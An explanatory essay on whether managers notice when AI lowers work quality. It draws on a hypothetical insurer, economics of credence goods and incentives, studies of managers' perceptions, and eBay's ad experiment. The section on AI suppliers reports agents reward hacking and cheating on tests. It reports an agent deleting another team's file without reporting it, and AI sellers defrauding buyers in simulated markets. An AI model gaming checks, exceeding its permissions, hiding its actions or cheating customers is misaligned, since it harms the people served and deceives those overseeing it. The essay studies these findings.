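# Whether managers can detect poor AI performance in their own businesses

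## The argument and what it assumes

Companies now give AI systems a good deal of work that employees used to do. Some critics expect that work to get worse without managers and investors noticing, because they often do not understand it well enough to judge it. Whether the critics are right depends partly on AI and partly on an old question in economics, which is how firms buy and reward work whose quality is hard to see.

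A hypothetical home insurer handles 50,000 claims a year. Its 60 claims handlers read the files, look at photographs of the damage and decide what each policy covers. About 4 percent of their decisions are wrong, meaning that they refuse to pay for damage the policy covers or pay for damage it doesn't. The firm buys an AI system to make these decisions, keeps five handlers to review them and dismisses the rest. If the share of wrong decisions then rose to 6 percent, which is a thousand more a year, would the managers find out?

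The managers' monthly report will probably look better than before, because it counts claims closed and days taken to close them, and both figures improve. Each is a proxy metric, a number that a firm tracks because the quality it cares about is hard to measure. Policyholders will not be much help, because for them a claim decision is a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. If the firm refuses a family's claim on the grounds that the roof was already worn, the family seldom knows whether it was. Someone may have to inspect the roof to find out. The time, money and expertise needed to check whether a piece of work is right are its verification cost.

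Part of the quality is also unverifiable. The insurer and the software vendor may both see that the system makes poor use of the photographs, but neither could prove it to a court or an auditor, so no contract can enforce anything better. A vendor who earns a fee per closed claim can then practise quality shading, which means cutting costs by reducing quality in ways the buyer does not measure, for example by switching to a cheaper model.

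The managers could ask an auditor to recheck a hundred closed files. The auditor would expect four wrong decisions at the old error rate and six at the new one, but luck alone often changes the count by two. If the auditor reports a problem only when there are eight or more wrong decisions, the old handlers' work would cause a false alarm about one time in twenty, and the audit would catch the change about one time in four. That second figure is the audit's statistical power, the chance that a test of a given size will detect a real change.

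### Doctorow's salesman and titotal's architects

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and technology critic, has repeatedly argued since early 2025 that a salesman can talk a boss into dismissing workers in favour of an AI that isn't capable of doing their jobs. In *AI can't do your job* (2025), an issue of Doctorow's newsletter Pluralistic, the boss was the United States government, the salesman was Elon Musk and the workers were federal employees.

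The longest example in that essay is radiology. A hospital could buy an AI as a second opinion and have its radiologists look again whenever they disagree with it. They would get through fewer scans and make fewer mistakes. In Doctorow's account, though, the real sales pitch is to dismiss all but one of the radiologists and have the last one review the AI's judgments at the machine's speed. People don't stay vigilant through long shifts of checking output that is rarely wrong, so the remaining radiologist is there mainly to take the blame.

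Pluralistic's *When AI prophecy fails* (2025) puts spending on AI at $700 billion and argues that everyone who invested is counting on bosses to replace workers. In a lecture excerpted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Doctorow described the promise that the boss will keep half of a dismissed worker's salary and the AI company will get the other half. Under that split, both gain even if the work is poor, as long as customers stay.

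Doctorow gives two reasons why bosses hand workers' jobs to AI: they don't understand the work, or they don't care whether it is done well. In Pluralistic's *AI "journalists" prove that media bosses don't give a shit* (2026), he accuses bosses of "profound and proud ignorance" of how useful work gets done. They imagine how they would do the job, ask an AI to do that, and declare the job done. The same essay also argues that companies hand over work they never wanted to do and do not mind doing badly. In *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026), Doctorow leans towards indifference. He writes that bosses who give a worker's job to AI usually don't care whether anyone does it well, and that this is why customer service is going to chatbots. Better measurement could help bosses who can't detect poor performance, but it would change nothing if they don't care.

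The pseudonymous blogger titotal told a longer version in 2025 as a short story, "Slopworld 2035". A corporation called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires 99 percent of the architects and offers clients a chatbot that turns their wishes into a 3D model. A property developer, Thom, uses it to design an apartment complex. The pictures look wonderful, but the basement is in the wrong place for the local pipes, the design has no boiler room, and the residents get black mould and enormous air-conditioning bills. Thom still makes more money than he would have with a regular firm, because Vastum uses investors' money to sell at a loss. The residents stay because a housing crisis leaves them little choice. The pattern repeats across trades until an AI-built warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

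titotal backs the story with a list of real cases of misuse but calls the scenario very unlikely, expecting public hostility to AI to bring in regulation long before things got that far. The more useful part for ordinary firms is an observation about jobs. The less people know about a profession, the easier it looks to replace with AI, and designing floor plans, which is what outsiders picture architects doing, is a small part of what architects do. It is also worth noticing where Thom fits. He finds out fairly soon that the building has expensive faults. He has no reason to mind very much.

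### Five premises

Neither writer sets the argument out in steps. For poor AI work to continue for long without the managers finding out, five things have to be true:

1. Contracts and metrics miss part of quality. If the insurer's monthly report counted wrong decisions, the rise from 4 to 6 percent would be on the first page.
2. Managers' beliefs about their own operations are often wrong. The insurer's directors may think of claims handling as data entry, and so not know which mistakes to look for.
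3. Managers cannot see a moderate decline in the firm's data. A jump from 4 percent to 40 would be hard to miss. Two extra errors in a hundred files are easy to miss.
4. The people whom the firm keeps on as checkers do not catch enough. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence that it is wrong. Checking may also simply cost too much, since, as Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue, the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.
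5. Customers, competitors and investors do not correct the problem soon. Doctorow expects companies to use automation for quantity at the expense of quality unless unions, regulation or competition stop them, and Luu, in *Why is it so hard to buy things that work well?*, doubts that market pressure does much to stop them.

The argument needs all five premises to hold at once. An insurer with useless metrics but excellent reviewers would still detect the decline, and so would one whose rivals advertised their lower rate of wrongful refusals. If each premise held in 80 percent of firms, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third. But the premises are probably not independent. Work that outsiders cannot judge is usually also hard to write a contract for, so the first and last premises tend to be true in the same places. Long-hidden decline would therefore be more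 common in some trades than this calculation suggests, and less common in others.

### Noticing, tracing, measuring, acting

"Detecting" a decline covers four steps, and a firm can get stuck at any of them.

Someone first has to notice a change. At the insurer, this might be a branch manager who is taking more angry calls than usual. Someone then has to trace the change to the AI, which is hard because complaints also rise after a bad hail season or a rewrite of the policy. It would help to compare the AI's results with those from a group of claims that the firm still handles the old way. But managers have to set up that group before they let the handlers go, ideally by assigning claims to it at random.

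Measuring the size of the decline is a separate task. The reviewers' count of mistakes isn't enough, because nobody knows how many they miss. One remedy is for the firm to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and measure how many the reviewers catch. If the five reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors and have also found 120 real ones, the true number of real errors is probably nearer 200, provided the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

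To fix the problem, the managers who bought the system must then admit that it disappointed, get out of a contract and replace the handlers they dismissed. The detection lag, the time from the first faulty output to when the people in charge accept that there is a fault, can therefore last years even when a clerk notices the fault within a week.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

An outsider who sees a company doing shoddy work with AI cannot tell from that alone what its managers knew. They may have been unaware of the problem, suspected it but been unable to prove it, or known about it and accepted it. The outsider may also be wrong about the work.

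| Situation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Managers did not know that quality fell | No internal warning reached them before outsiders complained; their metrics looked normal; they changed course soon after learning the facts |
| They suspected it but could not show it | Requests for audits; disputes over the cause; samples too small to settle the matter |
| They knew and accepted it | A business case that allows for extra errors; money set aside for refunds; no change after clear reports |
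| Quality did not fall | Blind rechecks in which the AI's work comes out level with the old work or ahead of it |

Most of this evidence sits inside companies and becomes public, if at all, through lawsuits, inquiries and leaks. The public usually sees a reversal, such as a firm rehiring staff, which is consistent with every row of the table. Even a firm whose AI did good work might bring staff back because customers dislike talking to software.

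One of Doctorow's own examples shows how hard the sorting is. In 2025 the publisher Hearst distributed a summer reading guide full of books that did not exist. According to Doctorow's account in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, one freelancer was almost the sole author of the 64-page insert, a job for dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow concludes that the publisher did not care about quality. He may be right, but an executive who had never asked how long it takes to check a reading list could have made the same staffing decision. Doctorow also concedes that nobody knows whether the freelancer's boss told him to use AI.

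Managers who choose not to look are hard to classify. If the insurer's directors know that a decent audit would cost a day's revenue and still choose not to run one, they are unaware of the decline only in a limited sense, and are closer to the managers who accepted it. It also matters whose knowledge counts, because the five remaining handlers may know within a month what the board takes three years to learn.

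### When the AI's work is not worse

The argument assumes that the AI does the job worse, which is false for many tasks in late 2026. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks drawn from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human expert. In the benchmark's updated results, the top model won or tied roughly 74 percent of the time.

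AI systems score much lower on messier work. The Remote Labor Index consists of complete freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs, and human judges compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out and, less than a year later, on 15.8 percent.

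Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and caution that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The tests could also understate how useful the AI would be to the insurer, because they compare it with capable professionals. An AI that loses to an expert with 14 years of experience may still do better than a tired handler on the fortieth file of the day, which is the comparison that matters to the insurer.

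When AI does fail, a non-expert might not notice. On one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Reviewers had to open the model in the right software to see this. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, while human judges had put it at 6.25 percent. A firm that relied on a similar tool to check its AI could greatly overestimate how well the AI performs.

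The data company Surge AI gives an example similar to that of the invented insurer. It asked models to assess a hail-damage claim from photographs and a storm map. The models placed the house inside the hail zone when the map showed it outside, missed hail damage visible in the photographs, and presented their conclusions in a clean, confident table. Surge has an interest in showing hard cases because it sells expert-made data to AI developers, so the example is good evidence that such errors happen but can't reliably show how common they are.

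Doctorow's one-sentence version of the argument is much blunter than his position, which accepts that AI can improve work. He had a transcription model go through 30 hours of podcasts to find a quotation he half remembered, then checked the passage against the audio. He writes that workers who say AI has made their work much better are right, and so are those who say the opposite, because the result depends on who decides how to use the tool. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) reports that he considers AI useful and expects no mass unemployment.

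The other limit is that a firm unable to measure quality will miss improvements as well. Suppose the insurer's AI had cut wrong decisions from 4 percent to 2. Finding only one error in a sample of a hundred files would be weak evidence of improvement, because the old handlers would have had one or none about one time in eleven. Only a sample with no errors would be persuasive, and at the new rate the auditor would draw such a sample about 13 percent of the time. Managers in that position could easily scrap a good system after one embarrassing mistake. More often, perhaps, they would go by cost, which they can see, and keep whichever option is cheaper. Whether the cheaper option is also the worse one depends on how well the AI does the particular job, not on whether managers can measure its quality.

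## Quality that contracts and metrics leave out

The hypothetical insurer's monthly report leaves out wrong decisions. Firms have gaps like this for different reasons, and the reason matters because a manager who can't see poor work is in a different position from one who sees it but can't act on it.

### Who sees the quality, and when

Sometimes nobody on the buyer's side can detect poor work. When an insurer refuses a family's claim over a worn roof, its managers are often no more able than the family to tell that the refusal was wrong, because the claim file can support a refusal that an inspection of the roof would not.

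Managers discover other faults late. Economists call wine an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. That takes only an evening, but the insurer may learn that a refusal was wrong only when a court overturns it, perhaps 18 months later. By then the AI would have decided 75,000 claims and made about 1,500 more mistakes than the old handlers would have.

When quality is unverifiable, managers see the fault but can't use a contract to remedy it. If a clause requires "good use of photographs", for example, a judge has no way to measure whether it was met.

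The five reviewers can also know about a fault without the directors finding out, if the reviewers just correct the cases that reach them and the directors keep reading reports about closing times.

Poor work can last in all of these cases, but when poor quality is merely impossible to prove, managers still know about it. Showing that a contract leaves out part of quality therefore doesn't establish that anyone is unaware of the poor work.

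### Paying an expert to decide what you need

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence good. The usual example is a car repair, where the mechanic both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes what can go wrong. The mechanic can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the car needs (overtreatment), or do a small repair and bill for a large one (overcharging).

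They also collect some evidence that this happens. A survey for the US Department of Transportation estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. The Swiss figure may partly reflect doctors' own views of surgery, so it is weaker evidence of overselling than it looks.

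An AI vendor could do the same to the insurer. It could run a complicated claim quickly through a cheap model, or bill for a detailed review that never took place. Economists distinguish two protections against this. Verifiability means the buyer can check which service the seller provided, which stops overcharging. Liability means the seller must solve the buyer's problem, which stops undertreatment.

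Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested both protections, liability and verifiability, in an experiment with 936 people. Buyers did not know whether they had a large or a small problem. Sellers learned which it was, then chose a treatment and a price. In theory either protection should have made the market efficient, but only liability made a large difference. Verifiability had very little effect, and letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before also did little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still frequently gave buyers less treatment than they needed.

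This suggests that the insurer should make its vendor pay for wrong decisions. But the experimenters knew what each buyer needed, so they could enforce liability at no cost. The insurer would first have to establish which decisions were wrong, and the cost of doing that is why it has no figure for wrong decisions now.

### Paying for what the firm can count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, when a firm can measure only part of a job, paying for that part can make the rest worse.

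Suppose a claims handler spends t₁ hours closing files and t₂ hours investigating them. The firm pays α₁ for an hour's worth of closing and α₂ for an hour's worth of investigation. The effort costs the handler C, which depends only on the total hours. The handler then chooses the hours that maximise

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

Moving an hour from investigation to closing leaves C unchanged and adds α₁ − α₂ to the handler's pay. If the firm can't measure investigation, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for closing files makes it worthwhile to stop investigating. On a fixed wage both rates are zero, so the handler gains nothing by neglecting either task and may as well divide the day as the firm asks. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

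Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the firm has a good measure of output. A firm that can measure investigation roughly can reward it a little, but the handler's pay then depends partly on luck. In their model, the cost of that risk is half the worker's risk aversion multiplied by the variance of the pay. The firm should therefore offer weaker rewards for both quality and speed when its measure of quality is noisier.

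They use the theory to explain why a newspaper might pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. The theory also shows an advantage of the insurer's old arrangement. Fixed wages gave its sixty handlers no financial reason to hurry, even if they may have looked badly motivated. A vendor paid a fee per closed claim does have a reason to hurry.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared this would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils answers to the state tests to improve her performance rating.

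Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. The Greenville teacher is an example of Campbell's law. Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody is dishonest. At the insurer, fast closing may once have been a sign of good work, because well-organised handlers were both quick and accurate. Once the firm pays for speed, careless decisions are fast too, so fast closing becomes a much weaker sign of good work.

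Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. The insurer could pay a vendor per file to sort documents and keep salaried people to investigate damage. Paying the vendor a flat annual fee for everything instead would remove the reward for haste, but the vendor would still keep every dollar it saved on computing.

### Cost-cutting that the buyer can see

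Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled what a supplier does with that kind of freedom, using the example of a government deciding whether to run a prison itself or hire a contractor.

The supplier can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The benefit to the buyer and the cost to the supplier are

B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e).

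Here c(e) is the money cost-cutting saves, b(e) is the quality it destroys, and β(i) is the value of improvements minus their costs. Both sides can observe all of this, but neither can prove it to an outsider, and the contract is vague enough that the cuts don't breach it.

Here c′(e) is the extra saving from one more dollar of effort, and b′(e) is the extra damage. It is efficient for the supplier to stop where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, when the last dollar of effort saves one dollar more than the damage it does. A contractor stops where c′(e) = 1, because the contractor keeps the saving and the buyer bears the damage.

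Take c(e) = 20√e and b(e) = e, in thousands of dollars, so that c′(e) = 10/√e and b′(e) = 1. Effort is efficient when 10/√e − 1 = 1, which gives e = 25. The contractor sets 10/√e = 1 and chooses e = 100. A salaried manager would need the owner's permission to make the cuts. In the model, if the manager is impossible to replace, the two split the net saving evenly, so the manager sets ½(10/√e − 1) = 1 and chooses e of about 11.

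| Who decides on the cuts | Effort | Saving | Quality lost | Net gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient choice | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Outside contractor | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Salaried manager who needs permission | 11 | 67 | 11 | 44 |

The contractor saves twice as much as it would at the efficient level of cuts and does four times the damage, and the two sides together gain nothing. The buyer sees this happen and even expects it, so it insists on a lower price at the start. Reversing the cuts would not pay, because once the contractor has found them, they save 200 and cost the buyer only 100. The waste is the effort the contractor put into finding the last few cuts.

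In this model, the harm can occur even when officials understand the service they are buying well, because they have no contract clause to enforce. An outsider who saw the shabby prison might wrongly conclude that the officials didn't understand the service.

The result depends on how much damage the cuts do. If b(e) were e/10, the efficient net gain would be about 91, the contractor would achieve 90 and the salaried manager only 70. Contractors also have more reason than replaceable employees to look for improvements, although they get only half the value of each one because they have to negotiate payment for it. Hart and colleagues conclude that contracting out always lowers costs and can raise or lower quality. They suspect that it usually raises quality.

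They also assume that buyer and supplier are at least partly stuck with each other. If customers could judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, a contractor who let quality fall would have to accept a lower price, which would give contractors the right incentives. Some of the better evidence on whether real contractors behave as the model predicts comes from outsourced hospital cleaning.

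### When the supplier is an AI system

An AI system's vendor can cut costs by lowering the quality of the system's work, even though the system itself has no pay or free time to gain from doing less. The vendor could switch to a cheaper model, have the system look at four photographs per claim instead of twelve, or send fewer doubtful cases to a human. None of these changes would breach a contract that promises only a decision within a day.

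Hart and colleagues' model predicts that such a vendor will cut costs too far, but this prediction isn't evidence that vendors do. The damage might also be small, because when the price of running an AI model of a given quality falls, the vendor can save money without making the decisions any worse. Contracting out works well in that case.

The salaried manager in the model did better simply because of needing permission, which also suggests a remedy. An insurer could require the vendor to get its consent before changing the AI model or the number of photographs. System logs would record both changes, so a court could enforce the clause. It would be much harder to write an enforceable clause about how carefully the system weighs an ambiguous photograph.

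AI brings a further problem that a prison contractor doesn't. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that pass some check, and the check is itself a proxy metric. A model can learn to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of this in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing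 a report.

These rates come from tests of cheating, so they don't measure what share of a firm's own work an agent will fake. They are also imprecise. Faisal notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Counts of cheating can also miss cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts cheating in its own tests with an AI monitor and treats the results as lower bounds. Still, a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too wide for these uncertainties to explain, so a vendor's choice of model, which the insurer may never hear about, can matter a great deal.

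What an agent is told about a check can also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and forbade them to write code just to get past it. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when this was left out. Nobody offered the agents money, so the mechanism differs somewhat from Holmstrom and Milgrom's, but the effect on the work is similar. Models again differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

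An AI agent can also exploit a buyer's ignorance more directly. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, play the sellers and buyers in a credence goods market. Solving a buyer's problem was worth 10. The thorough treatment cost the seller 6 and always worked, while the cheap one cost 2 and worked only on small problems, which were half of all problems. With no special instructions, the sellers aimed to defraud buyers whenever the rules let them, and kept doing so over 16 rounds. The buyers looked for low prices and ignored which treatment would earn the seller more.

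When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to care about total welfare or fairness, fraud almost disappeared. Liability also brought all the buyers into the market, but did not make the sellers bill honestly. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports similar simulations in which AI sellers under liability always overcharged unless the researchers had instructed them to dislike unequal outcomes. These results suggest that the vendor's instructions to its system are part of the quality an insurer is buying, and few buyers would think to ask for them. However, an agent in a claims department may behave differently from one in a stylised game.

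### AI as a cheaper way to measure

The strength of premise 1 depends on the cost of measuring quality, which AI can lower. If a second AI could reread a claim file for 50 cents, the insurer could recheck all 50,000 of last year's decisions for $25,000, whereas its auditor checked only a hundred. AI reviewers can also be good at catching problems. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

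Cheaper measurement could also let contracts enforce some aspects of quality that were previously unverifiable. The insurer and the vendor could agree in advance on an independent AI reviewer and a fixed set of difficult claims, and tie the vendor's fee to the score. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, a better measure of how well claims are investigated lets the insurer reward speed and care without sacrificing either.

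However, Goodhart's law applies once the vendor's income depends on the reviewer's score, because the vendor then has a strong incentive to tune its system to whatever scores well. Automated reviewers can also give scores that are far too high, as the Center for AI Safety's judge did with GPT-5.5. The insurer could reduce this risk by keeping some of its checks secret and not tying the fee to their results.

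A second AI reading the same file can catch a misread policy or an ignored photograph, but it has no more evidence than the first. If the photographs don't show whether the roof was worn before the storm, both systems can only guess, and they may well guess alike. The insurer would still have to pay for inspections on at least a sample of such claims.

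## How well managers know their own operations

Cheap checks help a firm only if its managers run them, and managers who are sure the work is good have little reason to. The critics' second premise is that managers are often wrong about their own operations. Most of the research on this predates today's AI.

### Asking managers for their own figures

In the 1970s two teams of researchers asked managers how stable their markets were, then compared the answers with how much the firms' accounts and industry statistics had fluctuated. One team questioned 102 managers from 22 firms, and the other questioned 51 division heads at a single conglomerate. The correlations ranged from −0.29 to 0.21, where 1 means the answers track the records perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Both teams suspected that their questionnaires were at fault. The management researchers Starbuck and Mezias (1996),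 in *Opening Pandora's box*, thought the managers might be wrong. They searched several years of business journals for other studies that had checked the accuracy of managers' perceptions and found none.

*How well do you know your company* (Vermeulen, 2008) describes a survey of 70 managers on two executive MBA programmes. One easy question was how much their own business unit had sold the previous year, and the average answer was wrong by about 476 percent.

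That average is misleading because a few extreme answers account for most of it. About 35 percent of the managers came within 11 percent of the right figure. Another 35 percent gave figures at least 75 percent too low, and 24 percent gave figures between 3 and 49 times too high. Some may have been thinking of a different unit, such as a single team or the whole parent company. Managers with sales experience did no better than the rest. Starbuck (2004), in *Methodological Challenges Posed by Measures of Performance*, reports that across two studies only three-eighths of managers had fairly accurate perceptions, and that neither their specialism nor their experience made a difference.

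The other study is closer to the hypothetical insurer's problem, because it concerned quality. Mezias and Starbuck studied a large company whose chief executive called quality improvement the top priority. Every division had a quality department, managers received quarterly reports on quality, and 74 percent of them expected much larger personal rewards if their division's quality went up. Yet when the researchers asked for the current quality figure, seven in ten said "I don't know". Across the study's measures, 40 to 80 percent gave that answer. Those who named a figure were wrong by 715 percent on average.

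The company expressed quality in sigma, a statistical scale on which higher numbers mean fewer faults. By the usual convention, three sigma is about 67,000 faults per million and four sigma is about 6,200, so a manager who confuses the two misjudges the number of faults by a factor of about eleven. On this scale, the insurer's rise in wrong decisions from 4 percent to 6 percent would appear as a drop from 3.25 to 3.05, which few directors would question in a meeting.

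Mezias and Starbuck then asked the managers who had named a figure to give it as the percentage of products with errors. Almost seven in ten came within 50 percent of the correct figure, which suggests that the sigma scale had caused much of their earlier difficulty. But that margin is wide. If the insurer's error rate has risen from 4 percent to 6 percent, any answer from 3 to 9 percent would pass, so a director who still believed the old figure would pass without having noticed the decline.

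### Whether the errors matter

Starbuck and Mezias had warned in 1996 that researchers may create such errors themselves. Many questions about firms seem factual but require interpretation. A manager whose industry usually grows by 3 percent sees 10 percent growth as dynamic, while one used to 30 percent sees it as static. When Starbuck and Mezias asked managers to place their firms on a scale from "organic" to "mechanistic", one wrote back, "Do you mean do we grow it or do we make it?" Only five of the 70 managers could match their line of business to the official industry codes that researchers rely on. The records can also be wrong, and one study they cite found a 30 percent error rate in the research spending reported by Compustat, a standard database of company accounts.

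Sund (2016), in *A Test of Perceptual Accuracy and Overconfidence in a Strategic Issue Context*, similarly criticizes the older studies for comparing answers to vague questions with equally broad industry statistics. Maule and Hodgkinson (2003), in *Re-appraising Managers' Perceptual Errors*, replied directly to Mezias and Starbuck, raising doubts about the question format, the answers the researchers had treated as correct, and calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. These objections are stronger against questions about market stability than against a question about last year's sales, which has an answer in the accounts. Seventy people on MBA courses and one large company are also a small base for a claim about managers in general.

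A more practical objection is that nobody runs a business from memory. A manager who needs the sales figure can look it up in a minute, and one who says "I don't know" will probably do so before deciding anything important. Managers also seem likely to learn the numbers they have to use regularly. Starbuck's example is Compstat, a system that gave New York police officers daily counts of the serious crimes in their precincts and required them to submit plans for reducing them. Starbuck credits Compstat with part of the fall in the city's crime, which is debatable because crime also fell in cities without it, but officers who have to explain a number every day will surely know it.

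Managers can look up sales figures because accountants count sales, but nobody has counted the insurer's wrong decisions. A great deal therefore depends on whether its directors realise that they don't know what share of decisions are wrong.

Sund tried to measure that kind of awareness in *Perceptual Accuracy, Knowledge Calibration and Performance in the Context of Environmental Issues*. In the survey, 254 Swiss hotel directors estimated how likely it was that the number of elderly people in Switzerland would grow by 2025, which was practically certain, and said how sure they were of their answer. About two in three put the chance at 50 percent or less. Most of the directors who were far off also said they were unsure, and Sund concludes that the majority were well calibrated, although a fair number were overconfident. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a director who answers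 "50 percent" has already said he is unsure. His two answers would tend to agree however aware he was of his own ignorance. In the 2016 analysis, Sund also found that directors were more accurate when the issue mattered more to their business, which is some comfort if the insurer's directors think wrong decisions matter.

Sutcliffe and Weber (2003), in *The high cost of accurate knowledge*, found that companies whose executives saw their markets with moderate accuracy did better than those whose executives were very accurate or very inaccurate. Their finding is about markets, and a manager can misjudge a market while knowing well what goes on in the claims department. Das (2003), a former business executive, thought that researchers were wrong to concentrate on how inaccurate managers are. *Managerial Perceptions and the Essence of the Managerial World* says it is more valuable to ask where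 the errors come from and what they lead to. Economists at eBay later answered both questions about one expensive belief.

### eBay's search advertising

In 2011 eBay was one of the ten biggest buyers of internet advertising in the United States. It paid Google and other search engines each time somebody clicked on one of its search ads, the links that appear next to ordinary search results. Its software managed bids on more than 100 million keywords and combinations of keywords. The company had better data on these ads than most managers have on any part of their business, because it could see which visitors came from an ad, what each click had cost and what the visitor then bought.

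Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report what happened when eBay switched off some of its search ads. The first test covered searches that included the company's name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012 eBay stopped paying for these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept paying for them on Google. Clicks to eBay from Microsoft's search engine fell by 5.6 percent, but most of that drop was seasonal. The economists used traffic from Google to estimate what would have happened anyway, and put the loss at about half a percent. Nearly everyone who would have clicked on the ad had clicked on the free link instead.

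Ads on other searches had a better chance of being useful, because somebody who types "used gibson les paul" wants a guitar and may not be thinking of eBay. The research company Nielsen divides the United States into 210 market regions. For 60 days eBay stopped bidding on all such keywords in 68 of these regions and kept bidding in the other 142. The economists picked candidate regions at random, then chose test regions from among them whose past sales had risen and fallen with sales in the regions that kept their ads. They kept the ads running in most of the country in case the ads turned out to be very profitable.

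The economists tracked "attributed sales", meaning purchases made within 24 hours of clicking on a Google ad. In the regions without ads, attributed sales fell by more than 72 percent, but total sales hardly changed. The ads added an estimated 0.66 percent to sales, and the margin of error included zero. A manager who watched only attributed sales would have thought that the experiment had badly hurt the business.

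Blake and colleagues also worked out what eBay would have concluded by comparing ad spending with sales across regions and dates, a common method in the industry.

| Method | Estimated return on ad spending |
|---|---|
| Comparing spending with sales | More than 4,100% |
| The same, allowing for differences between regions and dates | More than 1,400% |
| Experiment | −63% (95% confidence interval −124% to −3%) |

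A dollar of advertising brings back 42 dollars at a return of 4,100 percent and 37 cents at a return of −63 percent.

The usual method went wrong because the people who click on ads are often people who already want to buy. Suppose that in one week 200 people in one town and 400 in another decide to buy something on eBay, and that half of them get there through an ad that costs 50 cents a click. eBay spends $50 on ads in the first town and $100 in the second. An analyst would see sales double along with spending, although the ads caused none of the sales. Similarly, in eBay's real data, 10 percent more spending went with about 9 percent more revenue. Adjusting for regions and dates reduced the 9 percent to 1.3 percent, but this adjustment can't remove the effect of a sudden local rise in demand for guitars, for example. Records of ten times as many clicks would have made the estimate more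 precise without correcting the error.

The ads did bring in new users and increase purchases by people who had bought only one or two things in the previous year. But most of eBay's spending went on clicks by frequent buyers, who would have bought anyway.

These are short-term results from a very famous company, and a little-known shop might find its ads well worth the money. Even so, the case supports the critics' premise more strongly than the forgotten sales figures do. A manager can easily look up a forgotten figure, but eBay's numbers supported the false belief, so checking them would have made a manager more convinced of it. The case also counts against the idea that such beliefs must last, because eBay's own economists found the mistake with a two-month test.

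The insurer could make the same mistake about its AI. If its staff give the AI the simple claims and keep the difficult ones, the AI's claims will close faster and cause fewer complaints than the staff's, even if the AI decides them worse than a person would have. The directors would then draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People who do the work might be expected to judge it better than people who read reports about it. The research organisation METR (2026) has tested software developers' beliefs about AI in two trials, one from February to June 2025 and a larger one that began that August. In both, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

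In the first trial, tasks took developers 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19 percent figure is no guide to how they affect developers' speed now. The trial is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

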